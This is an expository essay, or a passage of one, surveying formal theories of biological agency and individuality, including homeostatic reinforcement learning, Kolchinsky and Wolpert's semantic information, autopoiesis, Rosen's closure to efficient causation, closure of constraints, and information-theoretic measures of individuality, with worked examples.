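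This construction answers the objection that organisms behave in ways a reward model can't describe, but it doesn't show that the reward is a norm the system could fail to meet. Because the reward is built to match whatever the system does, a bacterium that swims into poison counts as a perfect maximizer, and a Parkinsonian tremor can too. A reward function explains something only when it is simpler than the behavior it summarises or when there is independent evidence for it, such as physiological evidence. The construction also starts from a list of the system's observations and actions, so it presupposes a boundary between system and environment.

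### Reward as a return to a set point

Physiology is where homeostatic reinforcement learning looks for its evidence. Homeostasis is the process by which an animal keeps quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define a primary reward as an outcome that meets a physiological need. Let D<sub>t</sub> be the distance between the animal's internal state at time t and a set point. The reward for a step is the amount by which that distance shrinks:

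R<sub>t+1</sub> = D<sub>t</sub> − D<sub>t+1</sub>.

Suppose an animal's blood sugar has a set point of 5, and a piece of fruit raises it by 1. At a level of 3, the fruit reduces the distance to the set point from 2 to 1, so the reward is 1. At a level of 5, the same fruit moves the animal away from its set point, so the reward is −1. A conventional model with a fixed reward for fruit would treat hungry and sated animals alike, unless the modeller added hunger to the state by hand.

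Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. The reason is visible if one adds up the discounted rewards:

G<sub>0</sub> = D<sub>0</sub> − (1 − γ)(D<sub>1</sub> + γD<sub>2</sub> + γ²D<sub>3</sub> + …).

The starting distance D<sub>0</sub> is fixed, so the animal can increase its return only by reducing the discounted sum of its later distances. This requires γ < 1. With γ = 1, the intermediate terms cancel and the total over any finite period is the first distance minus the last, so an animal that starves all day and eats at sunset does as well as one that eats at dawn.

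Later work ties the theory more closely to particular nutrients. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine signals in animals with an appetite for sodium. It points out that most reinforcement learning theories don't address the physiological origin of reward, and argues that a nutrient's value should change with the animal's need for it. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses deep neural networks to extend the approach to long-term feeding.

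Rewarding a system for staying close to its physiological set points answers the objection better than giving it one point for each step it stays alive. The reward depends on the body's condition, and physiologists can measure the set points rather than invent them. But a room thermostat also reduces the distance between a temperature and a set point, and the same reward equation applies to it unchanged. Unlike the thermostat, the animal dies if its temperature strays too far, and the equation omits this difference. It takes the set point as given, and the set point stands in for conditions of survival that the model leaves out.

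The boundary between agent and environment is also oddly placed, because the body whose survival is at stake falls outside the agent. The 2024 nutrition model treats the dynamics inside the body as part of the environment, in line with Sutton and Barto's rule that the environment includes whatever the agent can't change at will. The agent in the mathematical sense is then a decision-making rule.

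### Viability as negative entropy

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to define what matters to a system without giving it a reward or a set point. They divide a physical world into a system X and an environment Y, which start in some joint probability distribution and influence each other until a later time τ. They then need a measure of how far the system still exists at τ, which they call its viability. Their choice is the negative of the system's entropy:

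V = −H(X<sub>τ</sub>).

If the system is certain to be in one particular state at τ, its viability is 0, the maximum. If it could be in any of eight states with equal probability, its viability is −3 bits.

Entropy is connected to survival because only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of an organism's matter are alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that, for the bacterium *E. coli*, the possible arrangements of its atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. If a system has 1,024 equally likely states and only four are viable, its chance of being viable is 4 in 1,024, whichever four they are. High entropy therefore guarantees a low chance of survival, even when we don't know which states are viable.

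Low entropy does not guarantee a high chance of survival. A cell frozen solid in a known configuration has very low entropy and is dead. Low entropy also does not mean that the same thing is still there, since, as the paper notes, a rhinoceros and a human both have it. The paper considers two alternatives. One is the probability that the system is in its viable set, which is closer to what people mean by survival but requires a list of the viable states. Researchers can work out this list for a glider, but doing so for *E. coli* would be extremely difficult. The other is distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which all net flows cease. This distance is undefined for many open systems, because a system that stays in contact with both a hot and a cold body may have no equilibrium to measure from.

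### Scrambling what a system has information about

Viability alone doesn't distinguish organisms from rocks, since rocks keep a low entropy for a very long time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore ask whether a system needs information about its surroundings to stay viable. They use the term syntactic information for the mutual information between system and environment, which includes every correlation, useful or not. Semantic information is the part the system needs to keep existing.

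To find it, they compare the actual course of events with one in which they have scrambled the correlations. The system and the environment each keep their own probability distribution, but the pairing between them becomes random. The value of the information is the viability at τ in the actual case minus the viability at τ in the scrambled case. They illustrate this with three thought experiments:

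- If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to crumble within a year. The value of their information is very low.
- If someone moves hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, they are about as viable an hour later as hurricanes left in place. A hurricane depends on a flow of energy, but not on information about where it is.
- Some birds hide food and remember where. If someone moves them to random forests, their memories no longer match the hiding places, and more of them die within the year. Their information has a high value.

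Complete scrambling measures how much the correlations contribute to viability in total, but not which of them matter. Suppose a system has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits that don't affect its survival. To separate the two, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the correlations partially. They merge some states of the environment so that the system's initial state no longer carries information about the differences between them. Among the mergers that leave viability unchanged, they choose the one that preserves the least mutual information. The amount that remains is the semantic information, which is 1 bit in this example.

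They also worked through a small model. Food lies in one of five places in a row, with equal probability, and the agent starts in the middle with exact information about the food's location. It moves towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one place of it. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy state that represents death and almost never leaves. The initial mutual information is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But if the food is in any of the three central places, the agent can eat at once, so which of the three it is doesn't affect the agent's survival. Merging them leaves three possibilities with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which have an entropy of 1.37 bits. About 60% of the agent's information is therefore semantic.

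Complete scrambling lowers this agent's viability after five time steps by 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for every bit of information it began with. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use this ratio to compare the benefit of information with the work needed to acquire it, which is at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit at room temperature. One bit that reveals which of two places contains a hamburger can lead to a million joules of energy, far more than this minimum. The ratio for the small model deserves less weight because it depends on how much entropy Kolchinsky and Wolpert assigned to death.

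The value of information can also be negative. In a variant of the model, the agent moves away from the food, and scrambling its information improves its chances of survival. This gives a formal definition of error that the reward constructed to fit any behavior could not provide. A system goes wrong when it uses information in a way that shortens its own existence, regardless of what its designer wanted.

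All of this concerns information the system has at the start. For information it picks up along the way, such as a bacterium's repeated measurements of sugar, they use transfer entropy, I(Y<sub>t</sub>; X<sub>t+1</sub> | X<sub>t</sub>), which is the information the environment's present state provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's own present state provides. The procedure is otherwise much the same. They scramble part of this flow, let the system and its environment run, and see whether viability falls.

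### How much of the standard is the system's own?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise utility-based theories for making information meaningful to the scientist who assigned the goal, not to the system. They admit that their own viability function also comes from the scientist. They defend it by saying that negative entropy is defined for any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, whereas a utility function usually suits one scenario. They add that a system must stay in existence to achieve almost any other goal, and that it may one day be possible to derive a viability function from the system's dynamics alone.

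The first of these defences has some force. Modellers don't have to tailor the formula to the case, and in particular they don't have to list the states that count as dead, as the modeller of the dividing cell did. But they can omit the list only because the formula doesn't test whether the system has survived. It measures how predictable a chosen set of variables is at a later time. The viability can be just as high if those variables described a human at the start and describe a rhinoceros at the end.

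*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to foraging and uses a different measure of viability, the forager's expected lifetime. The forager moves across a square plane at constant speed, burning fuel from a tank, and dies when the tank is empty. Food appears at random places and decays. The forager can detect a unit of food within a radius R and collect it within a smaller radius r. When it detects food, it turns towards it and keeps going until it has collected something.

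The team degraded the sensor by adding a random error to the direction in which the forager turns. A noise parameter η runs from 0, a perfect sensor, to 1, a completely random direction, and each detection gives the forager log₂(1/η) bits of information. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. At first, more noise barely changed the forager's expected lifetime, but past a critical level the lifetime dropped sharply.

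Simple geometry explains where the drop begins. A forager that heads slightly the wrong way still collects the food as long as it passes within r of it. For food at the edge of the sensor's range, the largest harmless error is the angle whose sine is r/R, which gives a threshold of

log₂(π / arcsin(r/R)) bits.

In the simulations, R was four times r, so the forager could tolerate an error of about 14.5 degrees, and the threshold is about 3.6 bits per detection. More precise information only slightly reduces the distance it travels. The threshold does not depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel, and it stayed the same when three kinds of random search replaced straight-line searching.

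A forager with a useless sensor can still find food by chance. At the speed used for the main simulations, the team's formula gives it an average lifetime of about 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts. It starts with half a tank, so it would last only 0.5 times as long as a full tank if it found no food.

Sowinski and colleagues call their viability function endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system itself, unlike a utility function. That description is hard to accept for the forager, because they wrote the rule that an empty tank means death, and the forager neither builds nor repairs anything. Expected lifetime also equals the undiscounted return from a reward of 1 for each step alive, which was 20 for the foraging cell above. The result about the threshold is equally informative if the standard of survival is the modeller's, because it measures how much of the forager's information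 matters for a given standard.

### Choosing the system first

Every quantity in this theory depends on how the world is first divided into system and environment, on the time τ, and on the initial probabilities. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices less arbitrary by searching for the ones that give the most semantic information. The more semantic information a physical system had, the more it would count as an agent, and the search could identify agents automatically. They leave the search, and the choice of which of their measures it should maximize, to future work.

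Such a search would have to consider more than fixed sets of variables. The theory currently assumes that the division stays constant from the start until τ, with growing systems mentioned as a case for later work. A fixed boundary can give a misleading result for a glider. If the boundary surrounds the patch of grid that contains the glider, and each of the glider's four phases is equally likely at the start, the patch has an entropy of 2 bits and a viability of −2. Once the glider has left, every cell in the patch is certain to be dead, and the patch's viability has risen to 0, the highest possible value.

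## Definitions of a self-producing organisation

Kolchinsky and Wolpert could calculate a system's viability only after someone had decided which variables belonged to the system. Several theoretical biologists have tried to avoid that step by defining a kind of organisation in which parts make and maintain one another. The system is then whatever takes part in this mutual production, and everything else is its environment.

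### Autopoiesis

Maturana and Varela proposed the best-known definition in Chile in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and it meets two conditions. The components must keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they must form a boundary that makes the network a distinct thing in space. A cell meets both, because its metabolism makes the membrane and the membrane keeps the metabolism from dispersing. A car factory produces cars, while other firms build its machines and walls. (Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of a simple autopoietic system in 1974.)

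Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation consists of the relations that make the system the kind of thing it is, and the structure consists of the actual parts that realise these relations at a given time. Replacing a bicycle's steel frame with an aluminium one changes its structure but not its organisation. A bacterium that has replaced its molecules and swum across a pond has a new structure in a new place but the same organisation, so the definition allows for both metabolism and movement.

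Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory of autopoiesis doesn't specify which constituents must depend on one another in a circle, or how. Circular dependence is common in nature. In the water cycle, seawater evaporates into clouds, clouds turn into rain, and rain fills the rivers that run back to the sea. Autopoiesis excludes the water cycle because the cycle makes no boundary, but this leaves open whether its circular dependence differs from that in a cell.

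### Rosen's three maps

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought the difference lay in the kind of cause that forms the circle. Given a function b = f(a), he calls the input a the material cause of b and the function f its efficient cause. In a chemical reaction, the starting molecules are the material cause and the enzyme that speeds up the reaction is an efficient cause. Physics can explain f only as a law of nature, but an enzyme in an organism has a further explanation, which is that the organism made it.

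Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out Rosen's scheme in three equations:

B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

In the first equation, metabolism f turns nutrients A into products B. In the second, a function Φ uses these products to make f. Rosen calls this repair, though it amounts to replacing the enzymes as they wear out. Something must also make Φ. If a further function did, something would have to make that function too, and so on without end. Rosen stops this regress by having B, which the system already produces, make Φ.

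It is not obvious how a product of metabolism can act as a function. Write H(X, Y) for a set of maps from X to Y. The scheme is then a chain of three maps, f, Φ and β:

A → B → H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

Metabolism is a map from A to B, and repair takes each element of B to a map from A to B. The third map, β, depends on a particular product b. Applying a possible repair map Φ to b gives a metabolism Φ(b), so b determines a rule that takes repair maps to metabolisms. If this rule is one-to-one, it can be reversed, and the reversed rule is β. Given a metabolism f, β returns the only repair map that produces f from b. If two repair maps both produce f from b, the loop does not close, because nothing in the system determines which of them to rebuild.

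In *Closing the Loop*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024) see two main weaknesses in the model. One is this one-to-one condition, and the other is the model's origin in the idea that each gene makes one enzyme, which biologists now consider too simple.

Rosen called a system closed to efficient causation if it makes all its own efficient causes, and held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way. According to *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010), few people dispute that an organism must generate its own catalysts. They disagree about the logic Rosen used to close the loop and his claim that such a system cannot be simulated.

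### Whether a computer can simulate a closed system

Rosen offered a mathematical proof that a system closed to efficient causation has no computable model. He used "model" strictly, to mean something with the same pattern of efficient causes as the thing it represents. A Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, has only one efficient cause, the head that reads and writes symbols, and the machine never builds that head. A simulation doesn't need the same pattern of causes, because it turns the original's efficient causes into data that the computer manipulates. Mossio and his co-authors grant that no computer can model life in this strict sense, but argue that a computer can simulate closure.

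Their tool is the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can express every computation a Turing machine can perform. In it, λx.(x² + 1) is the function that squares a number and adds one, and applying it to 3 gives 10. Any expression can serve as a function, an input or a result, and one can even apply an expression to itself. This is what Rosen's equations need, since B appears in them both as a product and as a function. The calculus also contains an operator Y such that, for any expression M,

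YM = M(YM).

A definition in which f appears on both sides, f = M(f), therefore has a solution, f = YM. Rosen's equations reduce to a definition of this form. Substituting the first and third into the second gives

f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A)).

One can find a solution by hand and program it in three lines. Let B be the function that turns anything x into a function that always returns x. Let f be the function that always returns B, and let Φ be the function that always returns f. Then f(A) = B, Φ(B) = f, and B(f) = Φ, so all three equations hold.

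The equations therefore pose no obstacle to computation. But in this solution the "metabolism" does not depend on its nutrients and nothing wears out, so satisfying the equations falls far short of simulating an organism. Mossio and colleagues suggest that closure may not capture every relevant property of life, and that a richer definition could reintroduce obstacles to computation.

Researchers still disagree about Rosen's proof. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued that it contains errors, and Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie replied that their criticism was wrong and irrelevant. The dispute matters to artificial life because Juan Carlos Letelier and colleagues have argued that autopoietic systems are a subset of Rosen's systems. If they and Rosen are both right, researchers' programs for simulating autopoiesis simulate something else. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues still hold that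 no algorithm fully captures this kind of circularity.

Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, questions the premises of Rosen's argument instead of the proof. Rosen assumes that one can model a living system as unchanging in time and independent of what it is made of. Korbak points out that enactivists, who ground cognition in the activity of a living body, cannot accept either assumption, though some of them rely on Rosen's conclusion.

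### Constraints and time scales

Montévil and Mossio keep Rosen's division between two kinds of cause, but they find it too abstract for practical work, because a biologist looking at a cell can't easily tell which things in it are efficient causes. Their replacement is the constraint. (Moreno and Mossio built a general theory of biological autonomy on the same idea in a book published that year.) Let A → B be a process in which A becomes B. Something, C, is a constraint on this process at a time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

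1. At scale τ, the process has a different outcome, as far as B is concerned, under the influence of C than without it.
2. At scale τ, the aspects of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process.

An enzyme meets both conditions. The reaction is much faster with it, and the enzyme has the same shape afterwards as before. It is a constraint only at the timescale of the reaction, because over shorter times it changes as it binds to the molecules it acts on, and over longer times it decays. Blood vessels are likewise a constraint on the flow of oxygen. Without them oxygen would only diffuse, and their shape hardly changes in the time blood takes to circulate. Fuel is not a constraint on the fire that burns it, because the fire uses it up.

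On this definition, a constraint directs a flow of matter or energy without contributing any of its own. According to Montévil and Mossio, the heart fits this definition even though it seems to give energy to the blood. They argue that the energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, which each beat depletes. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which directs the release of that energy and is the same after the beat as before it. The processes that constraints direct could usually happen without them. Most reactions in a cell, for example, could happen without enzymes, but some would take centuries.

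Constraints wear out, so something must repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces features the first needs to work. An enzyme, for example, depends on ribosomes, the molecular machines that build it. The dependence is direct if no later process contributes to the same feature. The number of copies of a protein depends directly on the messenger RNA that encodes it, but the protein's final shape depends on the RNA only indirectly, because other proteins help to fold it afterwards.

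A set of constraints is closed if:

1. each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other in the set;
2. each constraint in the set has at least one other in the set that depends on it, directly or indirectly;
3. the set cannot be split into two sets that are each closed.

Montévil and Mossio illustrate closure with five constraints. The middle three make up the system, because each depends on other constraints and also maintains others. The first is outside the system because it maintains no other constraint, though it depends on some. The fifth helps maintain the system and may be indispensable to it, but belongs to the environment because it depends on none of the others. A system that is closed in this sense can still constantly exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, because closure concerns only what maintains the constraints.

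### A membrane, an enzyme and a pump

A very simple hypothetical cell in a dish contains an enzyme that makes lipids, the fatty molecules of the cell's membrane, from ingredients that leak in unaided. A pump in the membrane brings in amino acids, which ribosomes join into new copies of the enzyme and the pump. For simplicity, an experimenter supplies the ribosomes and genes.

| Constraint | What it channels | What it depends on directly |
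|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | the conversion of ingredients into lipids | the membrane, which stops the enzyme from drifting away |
| Membrane | the movement of molecules into and out of the cell, and the folding of the pump | the enzyme, which makes the membrane's lipids |
| Pump | the entry of amino acids | the membrane, in which the pump folds into its working shape |

The enzyme, the membrane and the pump all meet the two conditions for a constraint. A single reaction leaves the enzyme unchanged, and the passage of a single molecule leaves the membrane unchanged. The pump changes shape as it moves an amino acid, then returns to its starting shape. The pump uses up the energy-carrying molecules that drive it, so they are not constraints on its work.

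The set is also closed. The enzyme and the membrane depend directly on each other. The pump depends directly on the membrane and helps to maintain the enzyme, though only indirectly, by bringing in amino acids that ribosomes then join. The second condition for closure allows this. Although the cell needs the experimenter's ribosomes and genes, they are outside the system because nothing in the cell maintains them.

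The enzyme completes a reaction in a fraction of a second, while the membrane has to last for hours, so a fast constraint maintains a slow one. The slow membrane in turn keeps the fast enzyme in place. Any loop of dependence that spans different time scales must include both kinds of dependence, because the loop ends on the time scale where it began.

If a poison stops the enzyme, the cell makes no new lipids and the membrane starts to leak. The enzyme then drifts away, and the pump loses the membrane it works in. Each part is therefore precarious. Montévil and Mossio contrast this with rocks and computers, whose parts do not disintegrate when the whole is broken or taken apart.

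Closure takes time because the constraints involved are precarious. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that a living constraint works only for a limited period, and that other processes must renew it within that period. A snapshot of a cell therefore can't show whether the cell is closed. Montévil and Mossio hold that one can find closure in any sufficiently long stretch of an organism's life. Dormant bacterial spores are a difficult case for this view. A spore can last for years with almost no activity, its parts neither decaying much nor renewing one another. Either the necessary stretch is longer than the dormancy, or the spore stops being closed and later becomes closed again.

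### Flames and hurricanes

This definition clearly excludes the water cycle. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another but don't constrain one another. The constraints on the cycle, such as the shape of the ground, come from outside it.

A candle flame is harder to classify. The hot region around the wick vaporises wax, which burns and keeps the region hot. The heat also drives an upward current of air, which draws in the oxygen that sustains the heat. The hot region and the current both affect the burning, and both appear unchanged after any one molecule of wax has burned. Because each also depends on the other, they seem to form a closed set of two constraints. Both disappear within moments when someone blows the flame out.

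A hurricane raises the same problem. Its warm core draws in moist air, and as the air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat that keeps the core warm. The circulation lasts for days while new air constantly replaces the air in it. If the flame and the hurricane are closed, closure doesn't distinguish organisms from other things that sustain themselves.

Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, reply that not every circular arrangement determines itself, and that self-determination requires a network of mutually dependent constraints. This reply works only if the hot region and the current are not constraints. Montévil and Mossio give a reason in a technical note. If a process takes something from C, C does not qualify as a constraint on that process merely because another process puts it back. Vaporising wax takes heat out of the hot region,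 and burning replaces it, so the hot region fails the second condition. An enzyme meets it because, by the end of its own reaction, it has regained whatever it gave up.

On a strict reading, this excludes the flame, but it doesn't settle which aspects of C matter. For blood vessels, the relevant aspect is their shape. Someone could claim that the shape of the hot region, not its heat, directs the wax vapour, and a shape doesn't flow away. López-Díaz and Gershenson state flatly that a flame doesn't produce or repair the constraints that sustain it. That is true of the wick, which the candle-maker supplied, but harder to judge for the hot region and the current. Montévil and Mossio don't claim that closure is enough to make something alive, and they leave open whether some complex chemical systems are closed too.

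### Where a closed set ends

In principle, closure determines the boundary between a system and its environment independently of any observer, since each constraint either belongs to the closed set or doesn't. Two kinds of cases complicate this.

One closed set can contain another. In the example of the simple cell, the enzyme and the membrane already form a closed set without the pump. Montévil and Mossio therefore count only the largest closed set in the available description, so that the heart and lungs, say, don't count as a system apart from the rest of the body. Because no biologist has a complete list of the constraints in any organism, a new discovery could always extend the boundary.

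The second is two organisms that need each other. If each of two symbiotic cells maintains constraints in the other, the largest closed set contains both, and neither cell would count as a system by itself. Montévil and Mossio give several replies, depending on the kind of dependence:

- **Loose cooperation.** In a group of people, some hunt and others cook. The cooks depend on the hunters only indirectly, because further processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of the cooks' bodies. The group then splits into separate closed sets, one for each person.
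- **Close symbiosis.** Here they count dependencies in space. Let K(V) be the number of dependencies inside a volume V. As V expands through the first cell, K rises quickly. It levels off at the edge of the cell and rises again when V reaches the second. The gaps between the rises mark the boundaries.
- **Cells in a body.** A single cell in a blood vessel has a negligible effect on the flow of blood. Only the whole tissue acts as a constraint for the body, so the closure of the cell and the closure of the body are separate, one nested inside the other.

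The second reply gives up part of the original aim. The method requires some advance knowledge of where the cells are, to choose a starting volume and a direction to expand it. It also replaces a yes-or-no criterion with a matter of degree. Montévil and Mossio call the method preliminary.

The beaver's dam, a problem for the 2009 definition of agency, is also a problem here. The dam channels a stream and depends directly on the beaver's teeth and limbs, and the beaver's body depends at least indirectly on the dam. The dam therefore has the same relation to the beaver as the pump has to the simple cell. The beaver and the dam can't be split into two closed sets either, because the dam alone isn't closed. Drawing a boundary that excludes the dam would need a further principle.

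### Fabrication and assembly

Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, a South African biochemist, returned to Rosen's diagram and tried to make it fit a real cell. His fabrication-assembly systems, or (F, A)-systems, distinguish making the components of a cell from putting them into working order. A ribosome joins amino acids into a chain, but the chain does nothing useful until it folds, and it folds correctly only in suitable surroundings. In a simplified form, the cell has three kinds of efficient cause:

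```
enzymes and other catalysts:   nutrients       ->  unfolded chains
conditions inside the cell:    unfolded chains ->  catalysts, transporters
transporters in the membrane:  dissolved ions  ->  conditions inside the cell
```

Each kind depends on another in the list. The catalysts make the chains, the conditions inside the cell fold some chains into catalysts and others into transporters, and the transporters maintain those conditions. Unlike Rosen's version, this one does not require inverting a map, so the one-to-one condition is unnecessary.

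Hofmeyr also includes instructions, which he calls formal causes. Some are inseparable from the thing they direct, such as the order of amino acids in a chain, which largely determines how the chain folds. Others are separate, such as the RNA that a ribosome translates. Separate instructions can change while the loop stays closed, so a cell can pass on a mutation to its descendants and still make all its own catalysts. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe such a system as closed to efficient causation and open to formal causation.

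The model's only environment is a supply of materials. In their earlier paper, López-Díaz and Gershenson added a second chain, in which external signals lead to internal signals, which lead to responses. The cell makes its machinery for sensing and responding the same way it makes its other parts. They then gave each process its own time scale, following Korbak's treatment of Rosen's systems.

The result can be written as a network of probabilities in which the present state of each part depends on earlier states of others. For example, the current rate of fabrication depends on the nutrients available now and on the catalysts that the cell assembled earlier. López-Díaz and Gershenson stress that this network is one possible way to represent the organisation. Deriving it from the diagram requires further choices, and it doesn't explain why the parts belong together.

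### Agency by deletion

The 2026 paper uses the extended diagram to separate four properties that biologists often run together:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the constraints it needs to continue, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system tends towards states in which it remains viable.
- **Agency:** the system uses an anticipatory structure that it has itself produced to change how it interacts with its environment, before the future state in question arrives.
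- **Open-endedness:** the system can change what it is able to sense, do or aim at, and does not merely choose among existing options.

López-Díaz and Gershenson start from the full diagram, which they count as a primitive but robust form of agency, and remove one group of relations at a time. Without sensing and response, the system is still autonomous because it makes all its own efficient causes, but it can't adjust how it interacts with its environment. Without separate instructions, it remains closed but is much less able to inherit changes. Further deletions break the diagram into two fragments. In one, earlier products influence later reactions, which is a kind of memory, but the fragment doesn't make all its own catalysts. In the other, two processes maintain each other, which makes it a candidate for minimal autonomy. The simplest case is a single chemical reaction.

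One diagram ranks below another if the second contains every relation in the first. Neither of the two fragments contains the other, so neither ranks higher. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against reading the order as a history of life, because evolution can skip a stage, lose a relation or leave part of the work to a host. A virus outside a cell, for example, doesn't regenerate what it needs to continue and is not autonomous.

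Removing sensing and response takes away agency but leaves autonomy, so deletion clearly distinguishes the two. It explains less about goal-directedness and open-endedness. No diagram in the series corresponds to goal-directedness without agency, and the distinction between them rests on a verbal definition of anticipation. Open-endedness would require a network that acquires new variables, and López-Díaz and Gershenson say they don't yet have complete mathematics for this.

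López-Díaz and Gershenson's account is also stricter than the one Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, which doesn't mention anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson group the 2009 paper with theories that identify agency with returning to a stable state, and object that such theories would count thermostats and flames as agents. The objection fits the 2009 definition poorly, because that definition requires precarious processes and so excludes thermostats.

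### From a diagram to a real cell

A diagram of a closed system doesn't show that anything in the world is organised that way. The three-line solution to Rosen's equations is an extreme example, since it has the right form but describes no organism. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept this point and treat a diagram as a list of candidate roles that experiments must confirm. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne made a related criticism in 2025, arguing that talk of biological agency lacks a proper research programme. If any flexible behaviour can count as agency, no experiment could show that an organism lacks it.

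López-Díaz and Gershenson respond with a procedure for testing a claim of closure:

1. State which phenomenon, boundary and period the claim is about.
2. Separate the lasting structures from the faster processes they channel.
3. Draw a graph of what produces, maintains or repairs what, including anything that comes from outside.
4. Disturb each supposed constraint, with controls for general damage, and check whether the effects match the graph.
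5. Interrupt a constraint and see whether the system restores or replaces it.
6. Repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries, time scales and ways of dividing the system into parts.

In the simple cell, a biologist could briefly block the enzyme and see whether the membrane deteriorates and then recovers. The claim of closure would lose support if the membrane stayed intact indefinitely, or if it recovered only because the biologist added lipids.

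They also propose several measures, including the semantic closure index. It is based on interpreters, their term for the structures that connect a signal to its effect, such as the receptors on a cell's surface. The index is the share of interpreters, weighted by their importance for viability, that the system itself produces or maintains and that make a difference when disturbed. If a cell relies equally on three receptors, makes two of them and gets the third from an experimenter, its index is 2/3.

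A second measure is meant to detect anticipation. An experimenter would test how much a system's internal variables improve predictions of its future viability, and how much disrupting those variables harms its adaptive behavior. López-Díaz and Gershenson require both because prediction alone could be a side effect of something else. In the slime mould *Physarum*, a single-celled organism that coordinates its movements without a nervous system, the internal variables might be its calcium oscillations.

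López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the measures as preliminary, and their profiles for slime moulds, artificial vesicles and other systems are expectations, not measurements. Some of the proposed tests are also better suited to calibrating the measures than to challenging the theory. If self-reproducing chemical vesicles scored highly for agency, for example, they would conclude that the measures were too permissive rather than reconsider the judgment that vesicles are not agents. Finding that a supposed agent only adjusts a fixed set of responses, or that its interpreters come from outside, would count more directly against particular claims.

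The semantic closure index also depends on a boundary, because an experimenter must know what is inside the system to decide which interpreters it makes for itself. The six-step procedure can show that a proposed boundary is wrong, but somebody has to propose one first. Proposing one is easy for a bacterium under a microscope, but in a simulated world made up only of variables and their values, nobody has yet picked out the enzymes, membranes and pumps that the procedure would test.

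## Statistical measures that pick out individuals

A simulated world is a collection of variables with probabilities for their values, so one can search it for individuals using statistics alone, without knowing beforehand which parts are membranes or pumps. A statistical measure scores each set of variables, or each pattern of values, based on how well the present state predicts the next one or how strongly the parts depend on one another. The sets or patterns that score well are candidate individuals.

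### Information that a system passes to its own future

In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) imagine visitors to an exoplanet who are looking for life but don't know what form it might take. The visitors could measure many quantities over time and look for groups of them that carry information from the past into the future. On this view, individuality comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others, as an ant colony contains ants.

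Divide the variables into a system, with present state S, and an environment, with present state E, and let S′ be the system's next state. The mutual information I(S′; S, E) is everything that the present state of the world reveals about S′. One can divide it in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The upper equation credits the system with everything its own state predicts and leaves the remainder to the environment. The lower one credits the environment first. In the journal version, *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer and his co-authors name three of these terms:

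- **Organismal individuality**, A* = I(S′; S), is how well the system's own state predicts its next one.
- **Colonial individuality**, A = I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- **Environmental determination**, nC = I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. When it is zero, the system is informationally closed.

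The differences are easiest to see when S, E and S′ are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| Rule for the next state | Environment | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S′ = S | a separate coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S′ = S | always equal to S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S′ = S XOR E | a separate coin toss | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A system that copies its own state and whose environment is unrelated to it scores 1 on both kinds of individuality. If the environment always holds the same value as the system, colonial individuality drops to 0, because knowing E is enough to predict S′ and the system's own state adds nothing. Exclusive or (XOR) makes S′ equal to 1 when S and E differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone predicts S′, but the two together determine it. Krakauer and colleagues associate high organismal individuality with organisms that carry information about their surroundings, and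 high colonial individuality with groups, such as microbes, that regulate themselves by constantly interacting with theirs.

The two copying cases follow the same rule and differ only in what the environment contains. If E always equals S, the rule could be replaced with S′ = E, so that the environment sets the system's state at every step. All three scores would stay the same, and the system would still count as closed. Krakauer and colleagues accept this. Closure in their sense requires only that the system's state already predicts whatever the environment does to it, not that the system is causally independent.

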